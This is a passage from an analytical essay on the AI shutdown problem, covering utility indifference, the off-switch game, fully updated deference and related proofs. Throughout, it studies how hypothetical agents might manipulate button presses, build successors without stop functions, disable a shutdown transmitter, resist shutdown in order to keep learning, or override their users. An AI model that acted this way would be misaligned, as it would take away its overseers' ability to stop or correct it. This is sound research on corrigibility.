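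This agent never destroys or presses the button, which is what the rule was meant to achieve. But it always scores 0. Half the time it shuts down although nobody has asked it to, and the other half it makes ten paperclips and someone presses the button. The rule's calculation gives the agent a score of 5 because it treats the action and the state of the button as independent.

A ten-step version has the same problem. The agent can make one paperclip per step, people press the button after the eighth, and after a press the score is the number of steps the agent spends shut down. According to a solution in the comments on Olah and Taylor's post, the agent shuts down immediately with probability 4/9 and otherwise makes paperclips until someone presses the button. Its calculated score is 50/9, or about 5.6, but its real expected score is 10/9, or about 1.1.

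Imposing the button's state from outside removes the agent's reason to manage the news, because linking a press to an asteroid no longer changes the chance of a hit. But the agent also loses useful information. Another comment describes a fair coin that the agent can see before making either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses the button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 after a press and a staple is worth 2 without one. The agent should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. Under the rule, it treats the press as independent of the coin, so it makes a paperclip every time, for an average of 1.5.

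Readers of the post disagreed about whether this is a fault. One thought the agent was doing what its designers had asked, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore effects through the button. The person who proposed the example replied that a good agent would notice signs of an approaching shutdown and begin stopping safely, without trying to influence the decision. This seems right for any machine that needs time to stop. For example, an agent running a building site should lower its crane when it sees someone reaching for the button.

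Ryan Carey's *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility* (2018) shows how much the agent can lose by ignoring evidence about the button. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to an imposed press and an imposed non-press, and has just seen someone put a finger on the button, which leads to a press 99% of the time. The agent will pay up to 50 cents for a coupon that pays $1 if the button stays unpressed, though the coupon is worth about one cent. If people plan to dismantle the agent should the button fail, it also has reason to spend resources resisting them, because it still gives half its weight to the case where the button doesn't work.

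Carey's first remedy is to update the weights based on what the agent has observed, including the finger on the button. The agent then values the coupon correctly. But a shutdown button is meant for agents that malfunction, and an agent with a faulty model might be almost certain that nobody will press it. That agent would stop preparing for a press and could resist one, which Carey considers a fatal objection.

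Carey's second remedy gives a press of the shutdown button a minimum weight, however unlikely the agent thinks a press is. This keeps the safety term in the agent's calculations, but the agent then puts too many resources into anything that is useful only after a press. Carey doubts that any scheme can always give some weight to shutdown and also avoid every bad bet. He thinks the loss may be tolerable if shutting down takes few resources and the agent already has them, and much greater in a volatile environment where keeping the button working takes many resources.

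### Why indifference conflicts with sane bets

A more general result came from a contributor to LessWrong who writes as Audere (2023). *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* concerns an agent that should pursue a utility function U while being indifferent to some event, such as a press. It considers two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
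- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected U than another given the event, and also a higher expected U given that the event doesn't happen, the agent prefers it.

An agent that broke the second condition would accept a worse result in both cases to change the odds between them, which is what a designer wants to rule out. The proof shows that no agent can meet both conditions in every situation unless its preferences are circular.

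The example is a war between Northland and Southland, which one of them must win. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but it can profit by betting on the result. It sends its bet by courier to someone in one of the countries. The courier argues for peace so well that whichever country he visits will probably surrender, leaving it a 10% chance of winning. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

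| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first option is to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. Betting on Southland instead leaves the odds of the war unchanged and raises expected U from 0.1 to 0.8, so by the sane-bets condition the agent prefers to bet on Southland. Sending the courier to Southland with that same bet saves the fee, which leaves the agent 0.1 better off whoever wins, so by weak indifference it prefers to do that. But a courier in Southland makes a Southland victory unlikely, so by the sane-bets condition the agent now prefers to bet on Northland. Sending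 that bet to Northland saves the fee again, so by weak indifference the agent prefers the option it started with.

The same pattern can arise for any utility function that doesn't score all outcomes equally. An ordinary maximiser of U automatically meets the sane-bets condition, so it has to break weak indifference, and in some situations it will give something up to change the odds of a button press. The 2015 agent, judged by U_N, meets weak indifference and makes insane bets. Audere imagines offering it a bet on its own shutdown, with the result sealed in a container for 364 days so that the bet can't affect whether anyone presses the button. The agent gains one paperclip if nobody presses it and loses a million if somebody does. It accepts no matter how likely a press is, because its N goes up by one.

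Unlike managing the news, betting doesn't require the agent to influence the button. The agent only needs someone to take the other side of the bet, and anyone who knows how the agent works could win everything it controls. Its owners would bear that loss in the cases where they had decided to intervene.

Some readers questioned whether the two conditions are desirable. One commenter on Audere's proof compared two ways for an AI to raise human intelligence: running careful studies with people's cooperation, or releasing a virus that works faster and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans can have almost no risk of a press. An agent that meets the sane-bets condition then prefers the virus, because it gives the higher expected U. This is a good reason not to require that condition of a safe agent, since an agent can keep the chance of a press equally low by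 good behaviour or by manipulation. The objection doesn't affect the proof, which shows only that the two conditions can't hold together.

Another reader didn't mind if an agent with a shutdown button ignored the possibility of a press when betting, because that reader didn't want the agent to plan for doing well after one. Audere replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. He advises designers to decide in advance which condition their agent will break, and to limit how much it can lose as a result.

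## 2015: why the indifferent agent builds successors that cannot be stopped

The compensation term f has a second fault, which arises even when there is nothing to bet on. An agent that expects f after the button is pressed has no reason to make sure that its successors (any agents, subsystems or rewritten versions of itself that it creates) can be stopped. Soares and colleagues think this fault is harder to repair than the incentive to manage the news, because it comes from the compensation itself, which is central to the technique.

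### Theorem 6

As before, N is the score the agent expects under U_N if nobody presses the button, and S is the score it expects under U_S if somebody does. Both depend on the agent's first action. Theorem 6 compares two first actions, a and b, where a has the higher N and b has the higher S:

ε = N(a) − N(b) > 0,

δ = S(b) − S(a) > 0.

The indifferent agent prefers a, however small ε is and however large δ is, because its expected utility for any first action is N. S therefore does not affect the comparison.

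The theorem holds even when the safety term describes the danger correctly. Soares and colleagues assume that U_S gives a low score to any action that removes the agent's ability to shut down fully, such as building subagents that ignore shutdown commands. That low score has no effect on what the agent does before the shutdown button is pressed.

In the paper's example, the agent is about to write the software that will run all the heavy machinery on a construction site. It can write the software so that the machinery stops safely when someone presses the button, but this takes a little more time and computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra work lowers U_N by 0.01, that machinery still running after a press scores −1,000,000 under U_S, and that the chance of a press is 0.5.

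| Machines | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Expected utility, plain switch | Payment f | Expected utility, indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Without one | 100.01 | −1,000,000 | about −500,000 | 1,000,100.01 | 100.01 |

An agent with the plain switch writes the stop function unless it thinks the chance of a press is below about one in a hundred million. The indifferent agent leaves the function out however likely a press is, because doing so gains it 0.01.

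The compensation cancels the loss in the agent's score by subtracting the score the agent expects under U_S. When that score is −1,000,000, subtracting it adds 1,000,000. The compensation also includes the score the agent would have expected without a press, which has risen by 0.01 to 100.01. After a press, the agent therefore gets −1,000,000 + 1,000,100.01 = 100.01. Leaving out the stop function slightly raises the agent's score even when someone presses the button and the cranes keep moving, although the compensation does nothing to protect people under the cranes.

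Harsher scoring doesn't help, because if the designers change −1,000,000 to minus a trillion, f rises to match. Threatening to shut the agent down doesn't help either. Suppose the overseers inspect the software, catch a missing stop function nine times out of ten, and press the button whenever they do. N is an average over the cases without a press, and in those cases the agent still gets 100.01.

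Sanctions other than shutdown can give the agent a reason to write a stop function. If the overseers refuse to hand over the machinery until they have seen it stop, leaving out the function lowers N, so the agent writes one. But the agent needs the function only to pass the inspection. After that, it has no reason to keep the function working, and it would have a reason to remove it if doing so sped up the cranes.

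The same reasoning applies to repairs. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell its programmers about them. An indifferent agent that finds a corroded wire behind the shutdown button will not take time from its normal work to mend it. It will not take time to message the programmers either, unless doing so happens to serve U_N.

The agent may also lose its own ability to stop. It stops after a press because it then picks its action by U_S (Theorem 3), which assumes that it still has the combined utility function when the button is pressed. If it rewrites itself to run faster and the part that evaluates U_S slows it down, it has a reason to leave that part out, and Theorem 3 does not cover the resulting program. So an agent that fails requirement 4 may later fail requirement 1 as well.

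### Why the compensation can't simply stay fixed

Adding a fixed amount to U_S would not have this effect. Suppose the designers permanently add 100 to every U_S score. With a stop function, the agent then expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without one, it expects 100.01 if nobody presses and −999,900 if somebody does, so it writes the function. For now, the agent has no incentive to influence the press and a strong incentive to stay able to stop, as the designers wanted.

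But like any fixed value of stopping, a payment of 100 becomes the wrong amount after a windfall or a setback. Recalculating the payment keeps the two cases equal in value, but if the recalculation includes the effects of the agent's own actions, it also compensates the agent for any harm those actions do to U_S.

Recalculating the payment only after events the agent doesn't control requires separating those events from the ones it does control. The difference is clear enough for a thrown switch or a missing line of code, but most changes in an agent's prospects come from both kinds of event. An agent that wins the lottery had to buy a ticket, and a building site that falls behind in bad weather might have kept to schedule with better planning.

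Arbital describes a related dilemma, in an argument it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who both co-wrote the 2015 paper. The offset contains the best attainable U_S with a minus sign, which breaks Arbital's rule of thumb, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". In a task with many steps, the agent has to judge its own future choices, and it might do so in two ways.

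The agent might judge future presses of the stop button by today's offset. Suppose stopping scores 0 and normal work is worth 100, so today's offset is 100. If a windfall later raises the value of normal work to 500, the agent will recalculate the offset as 500 and accept a press. But by today's offset, a press after the windfall is worth 100 and carrying on is worth 500. Today's agent would therefore want its later self to resist, and if it could rewrite itself, it would have a reason to freeze the offset at 100, ending the recalculation that was meant to keep it indifferent.

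The agent might instead take the later offsets into account from the start. Its preferences are then consistent with those of its later self, but anything that would be disastrous after a press raises the offset it expects to receive if the button is pressed. Arbital concludes that such an agent behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function and that, if it can modify itself, it will not keep its shutdown function.

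### Recalculated normalisation hides the loss too

Value normalisation has the same problem. In the earlier example, a user chose between goals A and B. Normalisation divided each goal's score by its best attainable value, 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, which made both goals worth 1.

Suppose the agent does something that cuts the best attainable score on B from 0.6 to 0.1. If the designers keep the old divisor, B is now worth 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, and the agent counts the damage as a loss whenever it thinks the user might choose B. If they recalculate the divisor after the action, B is worth 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, as before. Recalculating removes the loss from the agent's total, even though a user who chooses B will get only a sixth of what was possible before the action.

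Recalculating both divisors also hides damage to A. An agent that let A's best score fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would still expect a normalised score of 1, so it would have no reason to do anything useful for either goal before the user chose. Utility indifference avoids this particular problem because it leaves U_N on its own scale and adjusts only the other goal.

The designers could do the same with normalisation by leaving A alone and multiplying B by the number that makes the two best scores equal. At the start the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and each goal is worth 0.9. Suppose the agent can raise A's best score to 0.91 by diverting resources from B, which cuts B's best score to 0.1. The new multiplier is 0.91 / 0.1 = 9.1, so B is worth 0.1 × 9.1 = 0.91. The agent gains 0.01 whichever goal the user chooses, so it wrecks B's prospects. This is the same problem as with the construction machinery,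 with multiplication in place of addition. If the agent reduces B's best score to zero, no multiplier can make the two scores equal.

### Three ways to lose a safety term

A successor without a stop function looks the same whatever the reason for the omission. But the reasons differ, and so do the repairs.

Theorem 6 covers an agent that has U_S among its goals and must give something up to keep its successors stoppable. Such an agent always leaves out the stop function, even when it would give up very little. Soares and colleagues explicitly include time and computing power that the agent could have spent on something else. Only changing how U_S enters the calculation will make the agent keep the stop function.

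Sometimes two versions of the software, one with a stop function and one without, have exactly the same N. The agent then has no preference between them, and which one it builds depends on something as arbitrary as which it considered first. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong proves a matching result for an agent that pursues a goal u and knows it will soon pursue another goal, v. The agent is indifferent between actions that affect only v, so it may make v harder to achieve later for no reason.

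The designers could fix this by telling the agent to pick the action with the highest S whenever several actions have the same N. But exact ties are probably rare, since even comparing two programs by U_S takes some computing time. The agent may keep an existing stop function because deleting code also takes work, but writing one for new machinery takes work too, which favours leaving it out.

The third possibility is that the agent never had the safety term among its goals, like Arbital's paperclip program with its added shutdown routine. On the construction site, an agent that cares only about U_N might expect 50 units of normal work from machinery that stops when told, since half the time someone ends the work, and 100.01 from machinery that doesn't. It would give up as much as 50 units to remove the stop function. The indifferent agent would give up nothing to keep the stop function,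 and nothing to remove it just to avoid being stopped.

No choice of f can help the agent whose goal never included U_S, because the compensation is added to U_S and this agent doesn't evaluate it. Its designers must give it a preference for stopping before compensation can matter. The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. When a trained model disables a shutdown script, that alone doesn't show which kind of agent it resembles, if any.

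### Requirements 4 and 5 pull against each other

Soares and colleagues point out that the conflict lies in the requirements themselves, so a better formula than f would not remove it. Requirement 5 is that the agent should otherwise pursue U_N. If this means that it should act exactly as a U_N maximiser would until someone presses the button, then it has to take the extra 0.01, because a U_N maximiser would take it regardless of the effect on U_S. Requirement 4 is that the agent should have reason to build only successors that obey shutdown commands. Whenever making successors obedient lowers U_N, even slightly, no agent can satisfy both requirement 4 and this reading of requirement 5.

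So one of the two requirements has to give way, and Requirement 5 seems the better candidate. The programmers want a button because they don't trust U_N, so it would be odd to insist on the last hundredth of a unit of a goal that may be wrong. But "pursue U_N, except where stoppability is at stake" isn't yet a specification. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should be willing to spend to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and leave the question open.

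Requiring an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what it takes is not workable. "Corrigibility" warns in a footnote that such an agent would use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the machinery has a hidden fault that would keep it from stopping. Each inspection cuts the remaining chance to a tenth of what it was and takes the place of 2 units of normal work. Because the chance of a fault never reaches zero, an agent that puts stoppability before everything else always has a reason to inspect again, and it never starts building.

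An agent with the plain switch handles this sensibly. The button is as likely to be pressed as not, and a failure to stop scores −1,000,000, so a fault carries an expected loss of 500,000 units. The first inspection saves 450 units, the second 45 and the third 4.5. A fourth would save 0.45. Each inspection uses up resources for normal work, which the agent does only if nobody presses the button, so it loses 1 unit on average per inspection. It therefore inspects three times, whereas the indifferent agent doesn't inspect at all.

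But with the scores used here, the same agent that maintains the stop function would also give up almost half its normal work to make sure nobody pressed the button.

A designer could compromise by letting the agent maximise N + w · S, where w sets how much normal work it should give up for each unit of S. On the construction site, any w above one hundred-millionth makes the agent write the stop function. But this brings back two old problems. Utility scales have no natural unit, so somebody has to choose w, and a value that suits one project may lead to endless inspections on the next. The agent can also raise N and S by arranging when the press happens, as it could with Arbital's fixed weights.

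Armstrong is comfortable with compromises like this. He says designers have to combine indifference with "more active measures". For agents that learn their values, he accepts that adding a preference for learning would upset the balance, but argues that designers could estimate the effect precisely. That defence is reasonable when the added preference is simple, but less reassuring for requirement 4, where the designers would have to specify what the agent should protect.

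*Corrigibility thoughts I*, a post on the limits of the concept, states requirement 4 broadly enough to cover sub-systems as well as sub-agents. It is hard to say what counts as a sub-agent. A crane's control program might count, and perhaps a spreadsheet that places orders on its own, but it is unclear whether a contractor the agent persuaded to finish the building would.

An obvious repair is to write the penalty into U_N. If U_N took away one unit for each machine without a stop function, the indifferent agent would write the function, because leaving it out would lower N. But as with the earlier penalties, the agent would have a reason to look for helpers that the definition doesn't cover. U_S doesn't need such a definition, because it can score the state of the site after a press, and a crane that is still moving counts against the agent whatever anyone calls it. U_S doesn't affect the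 indifferent agent's choice, though, so the penalty in U_N would still have to list the helpers it covers.

### What Armstrong's own version avoids

Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version averts the failure on the construction site. They don't explain how, and Armstrong himself claims less.

*Motivated Value Selection* contains two designs. One develops the 2010 offset, in which a random event can block the shutdown signal. In the simplest form, each world where the signal gets through is given the score of the otherwise identical world where it is blocked.

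Soares and colleagues' claim fits this design best. The signal stops the AI from outside, so shutdown doesn't depend on a safety term the AI might neglect. The AI also gains nothing by building machines that can withstand the signal, because it loses nothing when the signal gets through.

The drawback is the planning fault described earlier, in which the AI takes bad gambles because it plans as if the signal could never get through. The AI also has no reason to connect anything it builds to the wire that carries the signal. If it builds a fleet of cranes that run on their own power, the signal shuts down the AI but leaves the cranes working. This version has no safety term to lose, but the signal still won't stop the AI's successors unless the engineers connect each one.

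The other design uses the 2014 formula to switch the agent's goal from u to v, with a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal to switch. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the change.

This is the same compensation as f in a different setting, with the same consequence. Armstrong writes that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future "for a small epsilon of extra value now". He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but accepts that it may be undesirable. In a footnote, he concedes that the agent might have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might create subagents that lack it. He thinks a small tweak may resolve this but doesn't specify one. The two 2015 papers disagree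 about this design, and Armstrong's proofs support his more cautious footnote.

Indifference also makes the agent worse at pursuing its old goal, u. Suppose the agent can add 10 to u today or wait and add 11 next week, and it knows that it will switch to v tomorrow. Armstrong proves that it waits, because its calculation covers the case in which the process blocks the signal, and in that case waiting is better. After the switch it no longer pursues u, so it adds neither amount, even though it could have added 10 today.

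### The London example

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still treats the switching problem as unsolved. In November 2025 a reader replied that indifference, with a known tweak to prevent managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of letting people change an AI's goal at any time without giving the AI a reason to control the switch.

The reply describes two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob gets a signal on his receiver to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and he no longer earns anything for reaching the bridge. A compensating payment keeps his expected reward the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral when the button is pressed, he gets an extra £10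 for the delay.

The tweak calculates the payment at the moment someone presses the button, using everything known by then, including the traffic. This does remove the incentive to manage the news. In the coin and arm example, a payment that takes the coin into account makes a press after tails worth 0. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent won't give up anything to build it. Likewise, Bob gains nothing by getting Alice to press her button whenever he is stuck in traffic.

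So the reply is right about the switch itself, but by its own account Bob won't prepare for the switch. He would refuse to spend one extra minute on a route that passes close to both places in case Alice presses the button. He takes the fastest way to the bridge because he will be compensated for any distance from the cathedral.

The supplement also required the AI to preserve the code for swapping its goals if it could edit that code, and to install the same button in any new robots it built. We can test this by adding a choice to the London example that isn't in the reply. Suppose Bob's reward will be £100 if he keeps his receiver, and he can save a minute, worth £1, by leaving it behind. Without it, he won't hear about a press, so if there is one he will still go to the bridge, earn nothing for getting there and never reach the cathedral. Suppose also that the chance of a press is 0.1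 and that the cathedral is always ten minutes further away than the bridge.

| What Bob does | Reward without a press | Reward after a press | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the receiver | £100 | £90 + £10 = £100 | £100 |
| Leaves it, with a payment based on his actual state | £101 | £0 + £101 = £101 | £101 |
| Leaves it, with a payment that assumes he can hear | £101 | £0 + £10 = £10 | £91.90 |

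If the payment is based on Bob's actual state, in which he will never get to the cathedral, he receives the full £101, so he leaves the receiver behind. This is the same result as Theorem 6, with a radio in place of a crane.

If the payment is calculated as though he can hear the signal, it covers only the ten minutes' delay. Leaving the receiver behind is then worth 0.9 × £101 + 0.1 × £10 = £91.90, so he keeps it. This change improves on the 2015 formula, and it would also work on the construction site. If the designers calculated f as though all the machinery could stop, the agent would bear the loss of a million itself, so it would write the stop function.

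The safety term is now enough to make Bob carry a receiver, but he still makes no preparation for the second goal. Suppose a detour would add a minute to his journey and leave the cathedral only two minutes further away than the bridge. He would earn £99 if nobody pressed the button, and £97 plus a payment of £2 if somebody did. He expects £99 with the detour and £100 without it, so he goes straight on.

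Whether Bob keeps the receiver depends on how likely a press is. With a chance p of a press, leaving the receiver behind is worth £101 − £91p, which is less than £100 only if p is above about 1.1%. If Bob thinks a press is less likely than that, he leaves it behind. He is indifferent to the button as long as he keeps the receiver, but he can gain by also making a press less likely when he drops it. If he could disable Alice's transmitter for £0.50, he would do so and leave his receiver behind, for a reward of £100.50.

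The designers would also have to decide what the compensation should assume. Suppose a crane needs an hour to come to rest. If it counts as a machine that can't stop, the agent bears the loss. If it counts as a machine that is poorly prepared for stopping, the compensation covers the loss. And if Bob can send someone else to the bridge, the compensation has to assume that this person can hear Alice's signal too. Otherwise Bob can keep his own receiver and still save the minute by sending a messenger who doesn't carry one.

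## 2016 and 2017: leaving the decision to the user

An indifferent agent learns nothing when someone presses its shutdown button. It receives compensating utility and stops, whether or not the person had spotted a mistake. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an agent that treats a press as evidence about what it should be doing. This agent needs no compensating utility, because it expects to achieve its own goal better if someone can stop it.

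Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, contrasts this with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. People can't write down their objectives completely and correctly, so Russell wants machines that are uncertain what the true objective is, and expects them to be more deferential. The formal version is the assistance game. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, give its principles: the robot's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them from what the person does.

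### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell circulated the off-switch game in 2016 and published it in 2017. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U may be negative, and only the person knows what it is. The robot has three options:

- It can bypass the off switch and act, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
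- It can propose the action and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The robot's score is the person's utility, so the two never disagree about what would count as a good result.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 on average.

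The extra 8 is the harm that Alice's refusal would prevent, a 40% chance of a booking that would cost her 20 on average. If the person always judges correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

Δ = min{ P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0] }.

The first quantity is how much better waiting is than acting at once, and the second is how much better it is than switching off. In the example they are 8 and 18. Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot then has a reason to keep the switch working and no reason to press it.

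All of this depends on a connection between the person's choice and U. Suppose lightning had a 40% chance of switching Rob off, whatever the hotel was like. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the 2015 shutdown model in effect treats the person as lightning, because the person presses the button with a probability unrelated to how good the action is. They argue that this is why Soares and colleagues could achieve only indifference.

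*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) brings the shutdown button back into the assistance game. Every act has a yes-or-no shutdown variable, the person sends a command along with their preferences, and the robot can block or cause a shutdown. The robot still scores outcomes by the person's preferences. As the title indicates, uncertainty is not the only requirement. Non-Archimedean utilities, for example, allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another.

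### How well the person has to choose

The robot has to be unsure what the person wants, and the person has to choose well enough. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot's uncertainty is necessary when it learns from a person's comparisons, such as which of two risottos has the better amount of butter. The person in their model may mix up two recipes that taste nearly the same.

How accurately the person must choose for waiting to be the better option depends on how unsure the robot is. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. In Russell's example, waiting is then worth 18 − 26ε, which is more than the 10 from booking at once as long as she errs less than about 31% of the time. In a second example, Neth makes Rob more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice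 never errs, so an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to make Rob book without asking. The last two rows below extend the series.

| Rob's range for the hotel | Book at once | Ask an Alice who never errs | Gain from asking | Error rate above which Rob won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |
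| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Only the part of the range below zero gives Rob a reason to ask. As that part shrinks, Rob tolerates less human error, even though all four ranges are equally wide and Rob is, in one sense, equally uncertain in each.

Errors can arise because Rob mishears Alice, or because she is lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. Neth's 1.2% is probably somewhat strict, because in his model Alice is as likely to err about a hotel she would hate as about one she would mildly dislike. If people mostly confuse options that are close in value, as in the risotto model, their mistakes do less damage and Rob can tolerate more of them. But a high enough error rate will still stop it from asking.

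Neth also separates listening from deferring. Suppose Alice errs 2% of the time and Rob's range is −10 to 90. If she says no, Rob still expects the booking to be worth about 2.8, because it was so confident beforehand that it considers her refusal fairly likely to be a mistake. It is willing to hear her answer, but would then book anyway. It won't bind itself to her answer, because that would lower the expected value from 40 to 39.68. This distinction matters a good deal for an off switch, which is supposed to bind the robot.

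Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule a person who is probably mistaken, if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from writing down the correct goal. If Rob's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about Alice's preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard.

A person who reasons perfectly may also lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI always defers to a person who is better informed than it is, and never to one who is less informed. Suppose Rob learns that the hotel has halved its price but has no time to tell Alice. She would refuse because she only knows the old price, so Rob does better for her by booking. The result is awkward for systems that know far more about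 their own plans than their overseers do, even if it seems harmless for a hotel booking.

### Whether the robot wants to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under this theorem, an agent that can get free information before deciding should never expect to be worse off for having it. Neth questions two of the theorem's assumptions.

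The first assumption is that the agent maximises expected utility. An agent that instead gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as some decision theories recommend, may turn down free information because it might be misleading. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities, because it lacks the evidence for precise ones, may do the same. Designers could refuse to build such agents, as a referee of Neth's paper suggested. Neth answers that many people are cautious about risk and may want machines that are too.

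The second assumption is that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, as probability theory prescribes. Doing this exactly is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it. A sensible agent would also allow for the chance that it malfunctions. If the agent has any doubt, however small, that it will update correctly, there is some situation in which it maximises expected utility by refusing free information.

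These points show that the robot isn't guaranteed to defer. They don't show that refusals would be common, and some of the situations may be contrived. Neth replies that a single refusal could do irreversible harm, and that misleading signals, at least, are common in ordinary life. His point about signals seems the stronger of the two criticisms, since it applies to an ordinary maximiser that reasons without error.

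### Fully updated deference

Rob's uncertainty won't last, because every answer from Alice makes the next one easier to predict. Once Rob can predict them all, it gains nothing by asking. Alice loses little if Rob has learned her preferences correctly, but she may lose more if it hasn't. Suppose Rob's model of Alice covers only comfort and price, and puts the hotel's value to her between 20 and 60. Alice refuses the hotel because she knows the building is unsafe. Rob can only interpret her refusal as a mistake, and if it assumes that she makes mistakes equally often about every hotel, its estimate stays at 40.

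The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. All three are wrong. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, a programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI then rejects the first theory and considers the other two equally likely.

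Suppose that the best result under the correct theory is worth 1, and that people left to themselves would achieve 0.6 of it. The AI's options then look like this:

| Option | Expected value, as the AI sees it |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Accept shutdown and leave the matter to people | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which theory is right, then act on it | Nearly 1 |

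Among the first three options, the AI prefers shutdown, and its preference would be stronger with a million theories, since a guess would then almost certainly be wrong. This is the argument for assistance games. But if the AI expects to find out which theory is right, it prefers the fourth option to shutdown, however many theories there are, so it resists shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

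The post includes a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell first replies that staying switched on to observe is an action people might object to, since the AI could be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. He says that unless the AI is certain people would allow it to carry on, it should propose carrying on and wait, as in the off-switch game. If carrying on is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

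He also objects that the example gives the AI contrived starting beliefs. An AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. If the goals the AI considers leave out the true one but include one that differs from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, which is probably far more than they would manage alone.

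Yudkowsky answers that the AI doesn't have to become certain. It stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth collecting, then acts on the average of the remaining theories. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule people can currently write to leave that average far from human values. Even with a perfect rule, people couldn't stop the AI, though they wouldn't need to. If the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

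As the post points out, the two sides differ over whether the AI can end up with a wrong model of people's goals that nobody can correct. Russell's reply holds for an assistance game whose designers included the truth among the possibilities. But an off switch is mainly for cases where the designers made a mistake, and they could easily leave out the truth. His figure of 99.9% also depends on a small error in the goal causing only a small loss. If the goal leaves out a single thing people need, a powerful optimiser may sacrifice that thing entirely.

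### Carey's faulty systems

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already built small games in which the designers make this kind of mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In these games, the person recommends actions, and the system decides whether to follow them. A risky route is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, depending on a fact that only the person knows at the start. A safe route is worth 1.

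Nine in ten systems score these outcomes correctly. The tenth has a sign error and scores the risky route at 2 or 54. Both scores are higher than 1, so this system takes the risky route whatever the person recommends and whatever it learns about the unknown fact. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person can't earn more than 2 in any game, so they lose on average under any strategy.

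Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky route and tries several designs.

| Design | What the faulty system does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey the button | Ignores the order to stop | Negative |
| Fixed code makes it obey | Stops | 0.9 |
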